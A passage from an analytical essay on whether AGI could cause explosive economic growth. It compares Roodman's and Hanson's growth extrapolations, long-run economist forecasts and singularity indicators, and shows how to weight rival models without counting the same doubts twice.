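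Roodman's dates are so early because his model infers growth from the size of the economy and does not use the actual growth rate. Without random shocks, an economy growing at a rate g reaches infinity in about 1/(0.55 × g) years. For that to take the 28 years from 2019 to 2047, growth in 2019 would have to be about 6.5 percent, roughly twice the true figure. If we start from 3 percent and keep the rest of the equation, growth reaches 30 percent in the early 2070s instead of the early 2040s. If we start from 2 percent, it does so just after 2100. These corrected dates would be too late if the past sixty years were only a pause in the acceleration of growth.

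The slowdown makes sense if growth used to accelerate because of the feedback loop between population and ideas, which stopped working around 1880. Roodman's curve mostly describes an economy in which that loop still worked, and we can't tell from a curve fitted to the past when AI might restore it. Anyone who uses Roodman's 2043 as a date for AGI assumes that the conditions for acceleration already exist.

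Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, output takes off and then crashes to nearly zero because growth uses up natural resources faster than they recover.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. In a fully industrial economy it would double every 6.3 years. Each of these growth rates is more than a hundred times the one before. If the next jump were of similar size, output would double about every two weeks.

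Two or three jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson (2000), in a later version of the paper, says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. We now have another quarter of a century of data to check the preferred version, which puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020. Growth at the midpoint should be halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5 percent a year, and still rising. The world economy has grown at little more than half that rate.

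So both accounts of the acceleration overestimate recent growth. They are still good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but poor evidence about when they will next change.

### Forecasts based on the past century

Other economists have made long-run forecasts that give no special role to advanced AI. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past growth. Their median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.1 percent a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They wanted to show that climate researchers had assumed too little uncertainty, so they meant their range to be wide. If the forecast follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile would be 3.5 percent and the 99th about 4.7 percent.

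The table shows how much room this leaves for a boom. It assumes growth of 2 percent in all the other years.

| Years of 30% growth before 2100 | Average growth, 2010–2100 | Chance of an average at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 7.6% | About 1 in 4 million |

A forecast of average growth therefore gives almost no information about whether there will be a single explosive year, but it nearly rules out a boom of ten years or more. The last two rows are only as reliable as the curve, because nobody asked the experts about outcomes they thought less than 10 percent likely.

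Davidson discusses what is evidently the same survey and gives further reasons for caution. The organisers showed the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but not the earlier acceleration, and they didn't mention AI. On average, the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) presents projections to 2300 made for the research institute Resources for the Future. The projections start from a statistical model by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, which projects national incomes from about a century of data. The model's outcomes beyond the 99th percentile include cases in which income grows by more than 5 percent a year until 2300, which would raise the average person's income to over $10 billion a year.

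Rennert and colleagues thought such cases came from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from the data, so they capped growth. For periods of up to 150 years, the cap is at least as high as the fastest growth any country has sustained for that long. The fifty-year record is 7 percent a year, set by Equatorial Guinea between 1958 and 2008. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year for about ten years and by 2 percent a year for the other forty would hit that cap. Using past records as a limit makes sense for estimating climate damage, but it assumes that AI could not break them. But the caps changed fewer than 1 percent of the values at each end, so the model gave a long boom little probability even without them.

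A second source is a survey of ten economists that Rennert and colleagues conducted in 2019 and 2020, whose participants included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. The 99th percentile of their combined forecast for average growth to 2300 is 4.4 percent a year. Over that period, even a decade of 30 percent growth would raise the average only from 2 to 2.9 percent, well below 4.4 percent. The forecast is therefore compatible with such a decade, though the economists may not have had one in mind.

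### Tests for an approaching singularity

Another way to use history is to look for early signs of a takeoff. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. Whether it happens depends mainly on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If computers are easy to substitute, firms will spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper. Otherwise, the remaining inputs will limit growth.

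His 2021 version has six indicators. Two are whether productivity is growing faster and whether official statistics are missing more of the gains. The others are whether capital can easily replace labour, whether the owners of capital receive a growing share of income, whether capital is growing relative to output, and whether computers and software make up more of that capital. Productivity growth was slowing when he looked, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

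Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for twelve data series in all. In mid-2026, seven series (including growth in output and productivity) gave neutral evidence, three gave mild evidence of a takeoff and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

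Each series is graded against simulations of the values expected if it had stayed around its 2010 level, with its normal variation estimated from data up to 2019. A recent value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. By chance alone, twelve series would produce about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones. The actual score is a little higher.

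But both strong results continue old trends. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock were already rising before the AI boom. The researchers deliberately count the persistence of such trends as evidence. They also dropped Nordhaus's indicator for capital relative to output, because a takeoff could raise or lower it. Firms might build data centres long before the output arrives, which would raise the ratio, but very productive machines would eventually lower it.

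Ordinary economic statistics today are strong evidence against a boom next year but only weak evidence against one in 2060. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance of starting within three years and a 30 percent chance of starting later this century. She thinks today's statistics would have a 20 percent chance of looking ordinary if the boom were within three years of starting, and a 90 percent chance if it came later or never. Seeing ordinary statistics should then lower her 10 percent to about 2 percent and raise her 30 percent to about 33 percent, so her total for the century falls only from 40 to about 35 percent.

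### Averaging rival models

A forecaster who finds some truth in both readings can average them. She gives a weight w to the models that predict explosive growth after AGI and the remaining weight, 1 − w, to a rival view. The overall odds are

P(explosive growth) = P(AGI) × [w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the odds of explosive growth after AGI according to the models and the rival view. The table assumes an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives in time and sets p₁ at 90 percent.

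| Weight on the models | Rival view gives 0% | Rival view gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 66% |

Two people can therefore agree on the AI timeline and on what the models predict, and still give odds of 7 and 43 percent because one trusts the models more. For someone who mostly distrusts the models, the odds of explosive growth under the rival view matter just as much. Raising those odds from zero to 10 percent doubles her answer, so she should consider carefully whether zero is right.

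### What could justify a weight

The usual way to set a weight is to compare how well each model predicted the past. Suppose we begin with equal weights on Roodman's model and on steady growth. If growth as slow as that since 1960 had a 10 percent chance under Roodman's model and a 60 percent chance under steady growth, the weight on Roodman's model should fall from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.14

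The same data hardly count against the models of growth after AGI, since most of them are also consistent with ordinary growth until machines can replace most workers. If these models and their rivals each gave the growth of the past sixty years a 60 percent chance, their weights would stay equal. Steady growth since 1960 is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating Roodman's curve, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AGI would cause explosive growth.

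Over the past century, machines took over most farm work and much factory work, yet growth in the most advanced economies didn't speed up. That fits the view that the remaining human tasks hold the economy back, and it should somewhat lower the weight on models in which partial automation is enough for a boom. It is weaker evidence about an economy where few human tasks remain.

Rennert and colleagues weighted their economists by track record. They asked nine of them eleven questions with known answers and checked whether the true values fell inside each person's stated ranges as often as they should. Three did too badly to receive any weight, and the other six received between 3 and 30 percent. The researchers still had to use judgement, because the rule that maximised the combined score would have given one economist all the weight. Nobody can score a model of growth after AGI this way,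 because there has never been an economy with AGI.

Agreement among models may also be a reason to trust them, but a weaker one when they share assumptions. The models that produce explosive growth nearly all assume that people can turn output into more machines and AI workers, and that these can do most of what human workers do. If there is a 60 percent chance that this holds in practice, then even if ten models are built on it, their combined weight should be no more than 0.6. Agreement among standard projections to 2100 is also weaker evidence, since most of them assume that technology will keep improving at a constant rate.

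The models also extrapolate far beyond the data, to growth rates several times higher than any the world economy has sustained. Roodman similarly takes a prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation has gone beyond the conditions it suits. But a forecast of 2 percent growth after machines can do all the work also goes beyond the data, because every observation of 2 percent growth comes from an economy that ran on human labour. We should therefore trust both views less. A forecaster could give a weight of 0.4 to the models, 0.3 to a rival view that puts the odds of explosive growth at zero, and 0.3 to the possibility that both are wrong, in which case she might guess 30 percent. With an 80 percent chance of AGI, her overall odds would be 36 percent.

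### Erdil's doubts about his own model

Ege Erdil has this kind of doubt about *GATE*. With inputs he considers reasonable, the model can produce average American growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, but he doesn't predict such growth himself. Cunningham quotes his reasons, which are that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer" and that there is model uncertainty.

Someone can reject a ten-year boom that starts now and still think explosive growth is quite likely by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds for this century at about even. Erdil's first reason is about timing, so it belongs in the AI timeline and the ramp-up lag. Only his second is a reason to give the model less weight, and he doesn't say how much less.

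### Counting the same doubt twice

Discounting an estimate for model uncertainty can count the same doubts twice if the estimate already includes them. Davidson's 60 percent for explosive growth after sufficiently advanced AI allows for unforeseen bottlenecks and for the chance that theories fitted to the past will fail in a new kind of economy. Suppose a reader multiplies it by an 80 percent chance of AGI, which gives 48 percent, and then applies a weight of 0.6 because she worries about bottlenecks and untested theories. Her answer falls to 29 percent, although Davidson had already counted those doubts. If she has another reason for distrust that justifies a weight of 0.8 by itself, the right answer is 38 percent.

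The objection doesn't apply to the raw output of a model. Roodman's 1 in 10⁶⁹ doesn't allow for the equation being wrong. If we gave even a 1 percent chance to a rival view in which output never becomes infinite, the overall odds of that outcome would rise to at least 1 percent, and the model's own figure would no longer matter. Simulations that vary only a model's inputs need the same kind of discount. But if the inputs include a wide range for how easily people can substitute one task for another, the simulation already covers much of the doubt about bottlenecks.

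The same doubt can also be counted twice, once in the timeline and again in the weight given to the growth models. Suppose someone defines AGI strictly, as machines that can do nearly all human work at a competitive cost, and gives it an 80 percent chance. She then gives the growth models a weight of only 0.3, mostly because she doubts that machines will ever replace workers so completely. But AGI by her definition can already do this, so that doubt should lower only the chance of AGI, not the weight. If her other doubts alone would justify a weight of 0.6, using that weight instead raises her odds of explosive growth from 22 to 43 percent.

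Double counting can also push the odds up. Davidson's 60 percent estimate already rests partly on ten thousand years of accelerating growth, so a reader who raises it because Roodman's curve fits those years well is using the same evidence twice.
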